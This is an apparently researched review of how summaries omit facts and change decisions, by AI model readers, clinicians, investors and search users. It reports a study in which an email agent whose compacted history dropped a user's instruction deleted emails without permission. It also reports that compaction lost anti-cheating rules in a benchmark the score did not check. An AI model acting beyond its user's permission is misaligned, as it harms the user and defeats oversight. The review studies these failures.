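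The weights are still judgements of importance. A "critical" fact is one whose absence would, GPT-4 predicts, greatly alter the list of diagnoses. The method doesn't test this prediction by removing the fact, diagnosing the patient again and comparing the results. Schumacher and colleagues also mention an alternative metric that compares the diagnoses drawn from the conversation with those drawn from the summary. This is closer to a flip rate, although two different lists of diagnoses can still lead to the same treatment.

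## How often does a model reader decide differently from the summary?

Lee and colleagues tested summaries of company filings on two model readers, and about three in ten summaries changed the decision. Each model decided once from the source and once from the summary. A model can do this with no memory of its first answer, which would be hard for a person.

### The investment experiment

The sources were 300 extracts from quarterly filings, in which managers discuss the company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. They came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, and covered three quarters of the 2025 financial year. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarised each source in exactly 20 bullet points, with instructions to choose the most material facts and put one in each bullet. The summaries were 4% to 5% as long as their sources.

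The readers were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, small models from Google and Anthropic. Each predicted the return on the company's shares over the next quarter from the text alone. The options were "bearish" (a loss of more than 5%), "bullish" (a gain of more than 5%) and "neutral" (anything in between). Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and took the most probable option as the decision.

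The plain summaries flipped 31.5% of decisions on filings and 24.9% on calls, against noise floors of 7.0% and 5.7%. These figures are averages over two readers, Gemini and Claude. The published spread implies noise floors on filings of about 3% for one reader and 11% for the other. Both are far below the flip rates from the summaries on filings, which were 33.0% for Gemini and 29.9% for Claude.

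The result does not depend on dividing returns into three bands. With five bands, the summaries changed 36.0% of Gemini's decisions on filings and 30.7% on calls.

The decision also depended on which model wrote the summary. Lee and colleagues compared plain summaries by four models and found that, on average, two models' summaries led to the same decision on about 75% of documents. Some summarisers tended to push the reader towards "bullish" and others towards "bearish". Part of this disagreement is chance, since rereading also changes some answers, but an investor could still get a different view of a company by switching summarisers.

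### What the summaries dropped

To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues had a language model split the sources into atomic facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. A headline fact carries the main investment signal, such as "revenue rose 12%". A context fact affects how to interpret a headline fact, such as "most of the increase came from an acquisition". Boilerplate is routine background.

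Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost less context because the calls were shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullet points.

This shows that the summaries dropped context disproportionately, but not that the missing context caused the flips. To test whether it did, Lee and colleagues took the summaries that had flipped a decision, appended context facts that the summaries had omitted, and had the reader decide again. They repeated this add-back test with the same number of boilerplate facts, and again with facts chosen at random from the same document.

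| Facts restored | Filings: original decision returned | Calls: original decision returned |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37% | 33% |
| Boilerplate or random | 16–19% | 19–27% |

The second row is needed to interpret the first, because some decisions return by chance when the reader tries again, and others may return because any added text dilutes the summary's slant. Out of every 100 flips on filings, about 20 more returned with context than with other facts. Because the amount of added material was the same, this is good evidence that missing context causes some flips. The evidence from calls is weaker, since the gap was only 6 to 14 per 100 flips.

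Restoring the context left 63% of the flips on filings in place, so most of them remain unexplained. Missing headline facts may account for some, but Lee and colleagues did not test those separately. A misleading sentence or a change of emphasis in the original 20 bullet points could account for others, because the test adds facts without correcting what is already there. Some of the original decisions were probably so close that a small change in wording could reverse them.

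The labels also complicate the conclusion that caveats and comparisons are what matter. The labelling instructions told the model to consider whether the reader would interpret a headline differently without the fact. The choice between "context" and "boilerplate" therefore depended partly on the model's prediction of whether the fact would influence the decision. The test shows that a language model can pick out missing facts that matter, but not that a missing caveat matters more than a missing revenue figure.

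### Experiments with a known missing fact

The task is simpler if researchers choose the important fact before anyone writes a summary. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, wrote a paragraph about a specific risk for each of 12 American companies, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching. They inserted each paragraph into a condensed annual report and compared the model's judgement with its average judgement when neutral text filled the same space.

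The reader was the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a small model by current standards. In a 2,000-token report, the paragraph raised its probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. When the same model first took notes and then decided from the notes alone, the paragraph had no effect. An audit showed that this was because the model had left the paragraph out of its notes in all 24 runs, two for each company. When unrelated text extended the reports to 128,000 tokens, the model left it out in 21 of 24 runs.

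The notes had a tight length limit. The model usually recorded revenue, expenses and cash first, and often ran out of space mid-sentence. The result therefore applies to short, general-purpose notes, and a summariser with more room or a specific question might have mentioned the risk.

Flip rates can also miss important omissions from long documents, because they use the source decision as the standard. At 128,000 tokens, the paragraph had no detectable effect even when the model read the full report, although the model could still report its contents correctly for all 12 companies when asked. A summary that left out the risk would therefore not cause a flip. The problem was smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, on which the paragraph still had an effect of 3.4 percentage points at full length.

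Omissions can also change what an AI agent does. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email program, to carry out a task. When the record of its work gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from the summary. In a post on Simon Willison's blog, a user named Summer Yue describes telling an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. The agent's summary of a large inbox left out that instruction.

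*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation 100 times with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before the summary replaced its history, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the summary.

The summaries kept the instruction in 25 sessions and lost it in the other 75. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't (37%). Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction in the user's first message after the summary, leaving the summary and inbox unchanged. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

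This is close to an add-back test with a single fact, and it too explains only part of the change. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can also redefine the task. In one session, the summary had turned the request to suggest deletions into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails, and restoring the instruction would not have removed that plan.

### Fewer flips, but not none

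If missing context causes some flips, asking for that context should prevent some of them. Lee and colleagues wrote a second set of instructions that kept the limit of 20 bullet points but told the summariser to preserve comparisons, caveats and offsetting evidence where they affected the interpretation. They also tried merging plain summaries from two models, and auditing two context-preserving summaries to choose one.

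| What the reader received | Flips on filings | Flips on calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two plain summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The audited choice between two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Asking for context lowered Gemini's flip rate on filings by 11.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 17.7) and Claude's by 8.8 points (3.1 to 14.6). The reductions on calls were small enough to be due to chance. The intervals treat every document as independent, but most companies contributed about three documents of each kind, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

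Besides requesting context, the new instructions specified that another model would use the bullet points to make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement, and that the summary should preserve the direction and confidence of the source. Naming the decision in advance is useful for a developer whose summaries have one purpose, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of doing so from the benefit of keeping caveats. It also provides little evidence about a hospital summary that will go to readers with many different questions.

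The audit used one summary by GPT-5.4-mini and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent looked for places where they disagreed, searched the source for the relevant terms, and read short passages around them. It then chose the summary that overclaimed less or, if they were similar, the one with better coverage. In the Lockheed Martin example, this led it to pick the summary that kept both caveats. The agent could not edit the summary it chose, because edits in earlier trials had tended to remove context and make the decisions less faithful to the source.

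Most of the improvement came from the instructions rather than the audit. The audited choice had a slightly lower flip rate than a single context-preserving summary, but the difference could be due to chance for both readers and both kinds of document. On calls, the audited choice beat a random choice between the same two summaries, by 3.7 percentage points with Gemini as the reader. The full process cost $9.07 for the filings, compared with $6.69 for plain summaries, so even a modest benefit might be worth the extra cost.

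Longer summaries did not solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues tried limits from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 documents, with Gemini as the only reader, and the flip rate stayed well above the noise floor at every length. The reader's probabilities did move closer to those from the source as the limit rose, especially between 20 and 40 bullet points.

### Predicting heart failure from summaries

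A large medical experiment seems to give a more reassuring answer. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify patients with heart failure from summaries of their hospital admission notes. They summarized each of 64,734 notes in three ways. One summary came from a single request. A "structured" summary had one sentence on each of four topics, including medical history and the physical examination. A "distilled" summary condensed the structured one.

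The researchers then trained three language models to predict heart failure, separately for the full notes and for each kind of summary, and tested them on 9,815 held-out notes. The table averages the results for the three models. AUPRC averages precision over levels of recall, so it depends more than AUROC does on how well the model identifies the 22% of patients who have heart failure.

| Input | Average words | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 |
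|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.938 | 0.849 | 0.769 |
| Single-request summary | 262 | 0.927 | 0.820 | 0.742 |
| Structured summary | 195 | 0.921 | 0.805 | 0.732 |
| Distilled summary | 87 | 0.900 | 0.783 | 0.718 |

The abstract describes the shortest summaries as "about 20 times smaller" than the notes, but by word count they were 4.7 times shorter. The larger figure seems to come from dividing the percentage reduction in length by the percentage loss in AUROC, which the paper calculates as 19.8. The abstract also gives the AUROC for these summaries as 0.92, which matches the best of the three models, while the worst scored 0.873.

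Even with these corrections, the summaries kept most of the information needed to predict heart failure. With the shortest summaries, AUPRC fell by 7.7% and AUROC by 4.0%. A language-model judge gave those summaries the best score for avoiding fabrication, although they led to the worst predictions.

### Why the two results are compatible

Oss Boll and colleagues measured average performance against the patients' actual diagnoses, whereas Lee and colleagues counted how often individual decisions changed. An average can stay almost the same while many decisions change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out.

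Suppose a model makes a prediction for each of 1,000 patients and gets 900 right from their full notes. With summaries, it gets 50 of those 900 wrong but 40 of the other 100 right. Its accuracy falls only from 90% to 89%, even though the predictions for 90 patients change. The 50 new errors could all come from summaries that omitted something important.

AUROC can also hide changes because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the summaries lowered every patient's estimated risk by ten percentage points, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who ordered a heart scan for everyone above a fixed risk would order fewer scans.

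Researchers have measured this cancelling effect in compressed language models, which use less memory than the originals. The arithmetic is the same as for summaries, although compression shrinks the model instead of the text. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models with similar accuracy to the originals often gave different answers, and called these changes "flips". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those. Across all comparisons, the typical share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy.

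Retraining also helps explain the heart-failure result. Suppose the summaries usually leave out swollen ankles but keep the patient's diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. A model trained on thousands of such summaries can learn to rely on the drug instead. Oss Boll and colleagues also reset the cut-off used for F1 after each round of training. Lee and colleagues did not train their readers on summaries, so the readers could not learn what the summariser tended to omit. A doctor who has just started using a new summary tool is in a similar position.

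The tasks differed in other ways that favoured the medical summaries. The shortest medical summaries kept about 21% of the words in the note, while the investment summaries kept 4% to 5% of their sources. Evidence of heart failure can also appear in a note's history, drug list and examination, so a reader can often infer it from one of these when the summary omits another. If a note records a penicillin allergy only once and the summary omits it, the reader can't infer it from the other facts.

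Oss Boll and colleagues did not report how many individual predictions changed. Counting them would be simple, but interpreting the count would require knowing how often two models trained separately on full notes disagree, because training varies from run to run.

An average score can also stay the same because the test does not score what the summary lost. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents on long programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same when the software summarised their history more often. In one of the tests, the agents had to rebuild a program without breaking three rules against cheating, and the first summary dropped about one of the three on average. The agents could recover most other details by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.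 The test scored whether the new program worked, so losing a rule did not lower the score.

### An early method for preserving a prediction

Judging a summary by a model's decision predates the current generation of language models. In *Decision-Focused Summarization*, Hsu and Tan (2021) used a model's decisions both to write summaries and to test them. Their example was summarizing medical notes to assess the risk of pancreatic cancer, where a knee injury would be irrelevant however prominent it was in the notes.

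Researchers tested their summarization method, DecSum, on Yelp restaurant reviews. They trained a model to read a restaurant's first ten reviews and predict its average rating after 50 reviews. DecSum then built a summary by adding sentences from the ten reviews one at a time. It looked for sentences that together led the model to nearly the same prediction as the full text, reflected the range of opinions in the reviews, and did not repeat one another.

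The model predicted almost the same rating from DecSum's summaries as from the full reviews. On a scale of one to five stars, the average squared difference between the two predictions was 0.0005, compared with at least 0.34 for two ordinary summarisers. In a second test, the model had to pick which of two restaurants with equal early ratings would do better later. It was right 76.1% of the time with DecSum's summaries and 76.0% with the full reviews.

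DecSum had an unusual advantage because the same model chose the sentences and read the summary. The model had to process the full text first, and its selections would preserve its mistakes along with its correct predictions. Sentence order also affected its accuracy, which fell from 85.5% to 75.0% on 200 pairs of restaurants when the same sentences appeared in the order DecSum had selected them instead of their original order.

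Hsu and Tan also gave summaries of those 200 pairs to people recruited online, with three guesses for each pair. People were right 54.7% of the time with DecSum's summaries, slightly but significantly better than chance, and between 48.8% and 50.7% of the time with the three other kinds of summary. Hsu and Tan left the full reviews out of this comparison because people in a pilot study had found them overwhelming.

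## Do readers notice what is missing and allow for it?

The model readers that judged company shares had only the text in their prompt. A person reading a medical summary can also suspect a gap, ask the patient, or open the record. An omission therefore changes a person's decision only if they neither recover the missing information nor correctly allow for it. If people often do either, flip rates from model readers overstate the harm from omissions.

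### Judging from an incomplete description

Psychologists use the term omission neglect for the failure to notice missing information or take it into account. Much of the research is about shopping. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1992 experiment in which people read about either a few or many good features of a camera. Those with little or moderate knowledge of cameras gave similar ratings, with equal confidence, whether they had read about a few features or many.

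The 2003 experiments were designed to find the reason. In the first, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. They then listed the features that matter most when judging any bicycle. On average, they listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not. The description had influenced their idea of what they needed to know. A summary that leaves out allergies could affect a doctor in the same way, because it would not remind the doctor that allergies matter.

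The students may have assumed that whoever wrote the comments had picked the important features. Readers could sensibly assume the same of a summary, since a summariser's job is to pick the important facts. But Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the effect depended on how much the students knew about bicycles. The least knowledgeable students listed, on average, 2.31 features from the comments and 1.00 of the others. The most knowledgeable listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that could be due to chance. That group had only 18 students, so the evidence that expertise helps is weak.

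Seeing a fuller list of features helped readers more clearly. In another experiment, 98 business students read about three good features of a car. Before rating it, half of them divided 100% of importance between those three features and "all other attributes". The other half did the same with a list of nine features that included the three. Students with the shorter list gave the three features 80.8% of the importance and then rated the car 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4. Those with the longer list gave the three features 34.7% and rated the car 0.31.

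People sometimes rate a product lower when information about it is missing. In *More than Meets the Eye* (1985), people judged television purchases from descriptions of varying completeness, and the more information was missing, the lower they rated the purchase. People may be more likely to do this when they can compare products, because a gap is easier to see next to a fuller description. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that students rated a car lower when they also read about a second car with six other features. A doctor reading one patient's summary has no second description to compare it with.

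Readers who notice that something is missing do not always allow for it. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) write in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that consumers who notice missing information often guess what it is, and that guessing makes them more confident.

### When people know they have only one side

Shoppers may not realise that a description is incomplete. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) ruled out that explanation for its participants. The study gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative who had refused to stop talking to staff on the shop floor sued the shop for false arrest. Everyone read the background. Some students then read only the plaintiff's arguments or only the defendant's, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other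 students who had read both sides' arguments and voted.

People who read only one side were told repeatedly in the instructions that the jurors had seen both. Most of the arguments were easy to guess, and none added facts to the background. People's predictions still leaned towards the side they had read. The lean was stronger in a later experiment, in which 203 students watched films of actors delivering longer arguments.

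| Arguments people saw | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, written cases | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, filmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. People who had seen one side should have given wider ranges, because they knew less. In the written cases, their ranges were slightly narrower than those of people who had seen both sides (10.4 votes against 11.1), although their predictions were generally no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that a consistent story makes people confident. If so, a summary that drops the caveats could leave its reader surer than the full document would.

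The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is also when decisions flip most easily.

Since everyone who saw one side got the warning, the experiments can't show whether it helped, only that it did not remove the bias. A more pointed question did reduce the bias in the last experiment, where half the students had to say, before predicting, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Students who had seen the plaintiff's side predicted 7.1 more votes for the plaintiff than those who had seen the defendant's when they were not asked this question, and 2.7 more when they were. On average, students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they seem to have neglected the other side rather than underrated it.

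A label saying that a summary may be incomplete resembles the warning that failed to remove the bias. Asking an investor what the management might have said against buying the shares is closer to the question that worked. But neither experiment involved machine summaries, and the students were predicting other people's votes rather than making their own decisions. It was also easier for them to guess an opponent's argument than it would be for a reader to guess that a patient has an allergy the summary left out.

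### Reading silence as absence

A doctor who finds no mention of an allergy in a summary will often conclude that the patient has none. This is usually correct. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 5% have an allergy, and a summariser that omits one allergy in ten. Fifty patients have an allergy, and the summaries mention 45 of them. The other 955 summaries are silent, and 5 of those are wrong:

Share of silent summaries that are wrong = (0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

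A reader who assumes a patient has no allergy when the summary mentions none is therefore right 99.5% of the time. But if the patient does have an allergy, the summary has a 10% chance of omitting it.

Whether the doctor should ask anyway depends on the summariser. With the earlier payoffs, the omitted allergies lose an average of half a point per patient, compared with 5 points if the summariser never mentions allergies. If asking takes time worth 1 point, the doctor should ask only if the summariser never mentions them.

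Doctors rarely know how often a summariser omits things, and they learn it slowly from experience. In this example, only about one in 190 summaries that mention no allergy has left one out, and the doctor finds out only if the patient mentions the allergy or reacts to the drug. Improving the summariser can even do harm. A doctor who always asked about allergies because the old summaries never covered them might stop asking once the new ones usually do, and would then miss the few that are omitted.

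The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that a fluent summary can leave out an allergy, and recommends letting doctors verify high-risk items. That suits facts whose importance is known in advance. But summaries seldom mention travel, so a doctor has little reason to take the omission of a trip to Vermont as evidence that the patient stayed at home. The greater risk is that the doctor never thinks about travel at all.

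People can be too trusting even when the writer has a motive to hide something. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were too forgiving when someone deliberately withheld information.

### How often people open the source

Readers who don't suspect a particular gap could still find it by checking the source. The best figures on how often they check come from web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15%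 of visits.

The 1% may be slightly low, since the researchers counted only the first three cited sources. The difference between 8% and 15% could also reflect the kinds of question that trigger a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the difference remained after allowing for the query's length and form and each person's habits.

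A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension silently removed Google's AI summaries. On searches that would have shown a summary, this group made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.38 for people who saw the summaries as usual. The summaries cut clicks by about 38%, which Agarwal (2026) later revised to 39.8%.

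People who saw the summaries opened fewer websites, but they were as satisfied with their searches as the other group and thought it was just as easy to find information. They may have lost nothing that mattered to them, but a satisfaction survey would not reveal it if they had.

Chatbot users seldom visit outside websites either. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) examined the browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. The 5.4% is hard to interpret as a rate of checking, because some ChatGPT sessions involved no web search and may have had no source to open.

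Asking people to judge accuracy may not be enough to make them check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 undergraduates assessed answers from nine AI systems. They used ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked on only about 12% of them. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

Web searches are weak evidence of what a doctor or an investor would do, because most searches have little at stake and the AI summary often answers the question. Professionals have more reason to check, but they may not check for omissions. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), many of the health professionals read an AI summary first and then looked at particular graphs to confirm it. Someone who checks this way can catch a false statement, but will notice an omission only if the missing fact is near the data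 they are checking.

Links from a summary to its source also don't point readers to omitted facts, because an omitted fact has no summary sentence to link from. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a tool in which clicking on a summary sentence opens the patient's notes at the matching sentence. The 46 clinicians and medical students in the study rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average, and one said it made the summary much easier to trust. The study did not test whether the tool helped people find omissions, and it could make them trust an incomplete summary more. Highlighting the parts of the notes that the summary doesn't cover would address omissions more directly.

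### Critiques written by a model

A model can also help readers by pointing out a summary's faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But flaws include more than omissions, so the result does not establish how much critiques help readers notice missing facts.

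Later work on other kinds of text suggests that a critique can itself be wrong. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial of AI-written reviews of conference papers. Some survey respondents valued the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, while others complained that the reviews misread the papers.

Readers may also ignore a good critique. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that commented on clinicians' decisions at clinics run by the healthcare provider Penda. Penda found that the tool's most serious alerts were generally of high quality, but clinicians often did not act on them. Clinicians acted on more of these alerts after Penda introduced coaching and recognised those who used the tool well. A test of critiques of summaries would therefore have to record both whether the critique was right and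 what readers decided.

### Rating a summary without its source

Many studies ask people to rate how complete a summary is, and raters who don't have the source can still notice some omissions. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* recounts an online post by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-written discharge summary. The summary listed the drugs the hospital had started, but not why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician could tell the reasoning was missing because a drug listed without a reason is an obvious gap to someone in that job.

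Omitting the penicillin allergy leaves no such gap. A rater who sees only the summary cannot tell the 5 summaries that omit an allergy from the 950 that have none to report, so has no basis for scoring them lower. Someone who rated hundreds of summaries might notice if a product never mentioned allergies, but not if it omitted one in ten.

When raters can't see the full source, their ratings measure whether a summary seems complete. They may even favour a summary that drops a caveat, if the omission makes the text more consistent and its reader more confident. Raters at the Dutch hospital lacked the full records, so their high completeness scores are weak evidence about omissions.

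Some official guidance nonetheless relies on readers to find omissions. *Regulating the drafting fiction* quotes guidance requiring clinicians to confirm that the information an AI scribe captures is "true, accurate, and complete". A doctor who was at the consultation can check the note against memory, but a doctor who reads it a month later cannot. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that doctors may need access to the source to verify AI summaries.

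Raters should therefore have the source and specific facts to look for in it. The source alone is not enough, since clinicians in the *CARE* (2026) study who were looking for omissions found only about half of them. If raters can't have the source, first giving them a list of what such a summary should contain might make them less likely to assume it is complete. For example, the list would prompt them to wonder about allergies, but they still could not tell whether the patient has one.

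## What have experiments shown about people who decide from summaries?

Older experiments with human readers mostly tested whether people do a task as well with a summary as with the source, while newer ones test whether a summary shifts decisions in a particular direction.

Summaries can change which mistakes readers make without changing how many they make. Suppose one group of doctors reads the full records of 200 patients, orders ten unnecessary scans and misses ten necessary ones. Another group reads summaries of the same records, orders no unnecessary scans and misses twenty necessary ones. Each group makes twenty mistakes, but ten more patients go without a scan they need when doctors read the summaries.

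### Accuracy in the early trials

The US government ran the first large trial, SUMMAC, in 1998. People judged whether documents were relevant to a topic or sorted them into categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reports the results on its page *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference*. Summaries 17% as long as the documents halved the time people needed to judge relevance and lowered their accuracy, measured by an F-score, by 5%. In the sorting task, summaries 10% as long cut the time by 40% and the F-score by 14%.

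Neither fall in accuracy was statistically significant, and the organisers concluded that people had judged almost as accurately from summaries as from full texts. This is limited evidence, because a trial that is too small can miss a real fall of 14%. Readers can also recognise what a document is about from a summary that leaves out a lot.

Two studies from 2009 used harder tasks. In *Extrinsic Summarization Evaluation*, Murray, Kleinbauer and colleagues asked people to work out how and why a team had reached a decision over several meetings. Participants could move from a summary to the transcript, so the study mainly tested how well summaries help people find information in a meeting record.

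In *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*, Portet, Reiter and colleagues tested a BabyTalk program that turned about 45 minutes of a baby's monitoring data into a short text. Clinicians made decisions about as well from these texts as from graphs of the data, but they made better decisions from texts written by human experts. The experts had the same data as the program, so they must have either made better choices about what to include or explained it better.

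In *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013) asked 21 clinicians (12 doctors and 9 final-year medical students) to prepare for a first meeting with a cancer patient. Each clinician received one patient's full hospital records and three computer-generated summaries of another patient's history. One patient's records ran to 54 pages, while two of her three summaries were only two pages each.

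The clinicians answered ten questions about each patient and could look back at the documents while answering. They got 80% right in about 6 minutes with the summaries and 75% right in about 12 minutes with the full records. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval implied by the paper's figures runs from about 2 percentage points worse with the summaries to 11 points better, so the summaries were probably not much worse for answering these questions.

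Scott and colleagues asked the clinicians about facts that anyone would expect in a summary of a cancer patient's history, such as what surgery she had had and when she had relapsed, but did not ask them to choose a treatment. None of the questions was about allergies, so a summary that left out a reaction to penicillin would have scored just as well. When Pu and colleagues took their questions from full news articles instead, people with summaries did much worse than people with the articles.

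A trial with two patients is also unlikely to include a rare omission. If one summary in 20 lacks a fact that would change the patient's treatment, the chance that at least one of the two patients' summaries lacks such a fact is only about 10%. Recruiting more clinicians would not help, because they would all read about the same two patients.

The clinicians liked the summaries but did not want to depend on them. Of the 19 who completed a questionnaire, 14 said they would use a summary to locate information and then check it against the records. Only two said they would use the summaries alone. One clinician objected that the summaries did not show whether a patient's pain was under control.

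Later work has not settled how well people decide from summaries. Hsu and Tan's test with restaurant reviews, for instance, compared summaries with one another, not with the full reviews.

### Medical students and simulated patients

The most detailed evidence of a shift comes from medical students, who recommended more self-care and fewer tests when they read machine-made summaries of cases. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, started with 100 vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients, taken from medical exam questions and collections of skin cases. They made two further versions of each:

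1. GPT-4, acting as a doctor, questioned another copy of GPT-4, acting as the patient. The "patient" was to use only information from the vignette and answer only what the "doctor" asked.
2. GPT-4 turned the patient's answers into a summary in the third person.

Thirty-six medical students read these 300 texts and 500 others. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. They answered yes or no to three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in to be seen, and whether they needed a resource such as a test, scan or specialist referral. Four language models answered the same questions: GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

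With the summaries, the students made over 30% more recommendations to manage at home and 20% fewer to use resources. They also recommended fewer visits. The models' average recommendations stayed much the same.

The 30% and 20% are probably percentage points. Gourabathina and colleagues also report how often the majority of students and the majority of models gave the same answer, and those figures moved by similar amounts:

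| What they read | Manage at home | Come in | Use resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | 90% | 79% | 95% |
| Simulated conversation | 76% | 88% | 73% |
| Summary | 64% | 84% | 78% |

Since the models' answers barely changed on average, most of the fall in agreement about home care and resources probably came from changes in the students' answers. The changes in agreement about visits were not significant.

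### How much of the shift is noise?

Gourabathina and colleagues also compared decisions case by case and found that the students' decisions changed about 20% more than the models' did. This comparison is hard to interpret because the same model read both the vignette and the summary, while different students read each one, so some of the students' changes are ordinary disagreement between people.

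Students who read the same vignette can often disagree. If 80% of students would order a test for a certain patient and 20% would not, two students picked at random would disagree 32% of the time. The case-by-case figures include this disagreement.

The students agreed with one another less about summaries than about vignettes. Fleiss' kappa for the summaries was below 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

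The average shift is better evidence than the case-by-case changes, because random disagreement would not normally push decisions in one direction. But it can when nearly everyone starts with the same answer. If 95% of students would order tests after reading a vignette, any added confusion is likely to lower that share. The high agreement with the models suggests that most students did start near one end, against home care and in favour of using resources. The summaries may therefore have made the cases seem milder, or they may just have left the students less sure what to do.

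Missing facts could cause either effect. For a patient who needs tests, though, the reason matters less than whether the student orders them.

### What changed besides the missing facts

The summaries averaged 85 words and the original vignettes 96, and at least half of the summaries were longer than their vignettes. Any omissions were therefore mostly not caused by condensing a long record. Many probably arose in the conversation, because the patient could not volunteer a fact that the doctor had not asked about.

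One published example describes a 45-year-old man with an itchy rash on his eyebrows and around his nose. The vignette includes physical examination findings, such as greasy yellow scale on red patches with unclear edges. The summary omits his age and sex, and presents the greasy yellow scale as something the patient noticed. It also adds that he has no known allergies, which is not in the vignette and which GPT-4 made up when the simulated doctor asked.

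The experiment can't show whether a student who made a different recommendation after reading this summary was responding to the missing details, to the invented reassurance, or to hearing about the rash from the patient instead of a doctor.

The summarising step also can't explain the whole shift. Agreement between students and models about resources fell from 95% to 73% with the conversations, before GPT-4 wrote any summaries. Agreement about home care fell further at the summarising step, from 76% to 64%, so the summaries may have added to the shift there.

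Longer conversations were associated with more recommendations to manage at home (a correlation of 0.35) and fewer to come in (−0.56). If missing facts alone caused the shift, longer conversations might have reduced it by bringing out more facts. Gourabathina and colleagues noticed that longer conversations contained more repetition, which may have made the cases seem less urgent. But the simulated doctor kept asking questions until it reached a diagnosis, so the longer conversations may have involved different kinds of patients.

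The researchers also tested whether low-quality summaries explained the students' decisions. A summary's ROUGE-1 score, measured against the vignette, had a correlation of 0.17 with recommending home care and −0.24 with recommending a visit. Other measures of overlap and similarity gave similarly weak results. Surprisingly, students recommended home care slightly more often when the summary was closer to the vignette.

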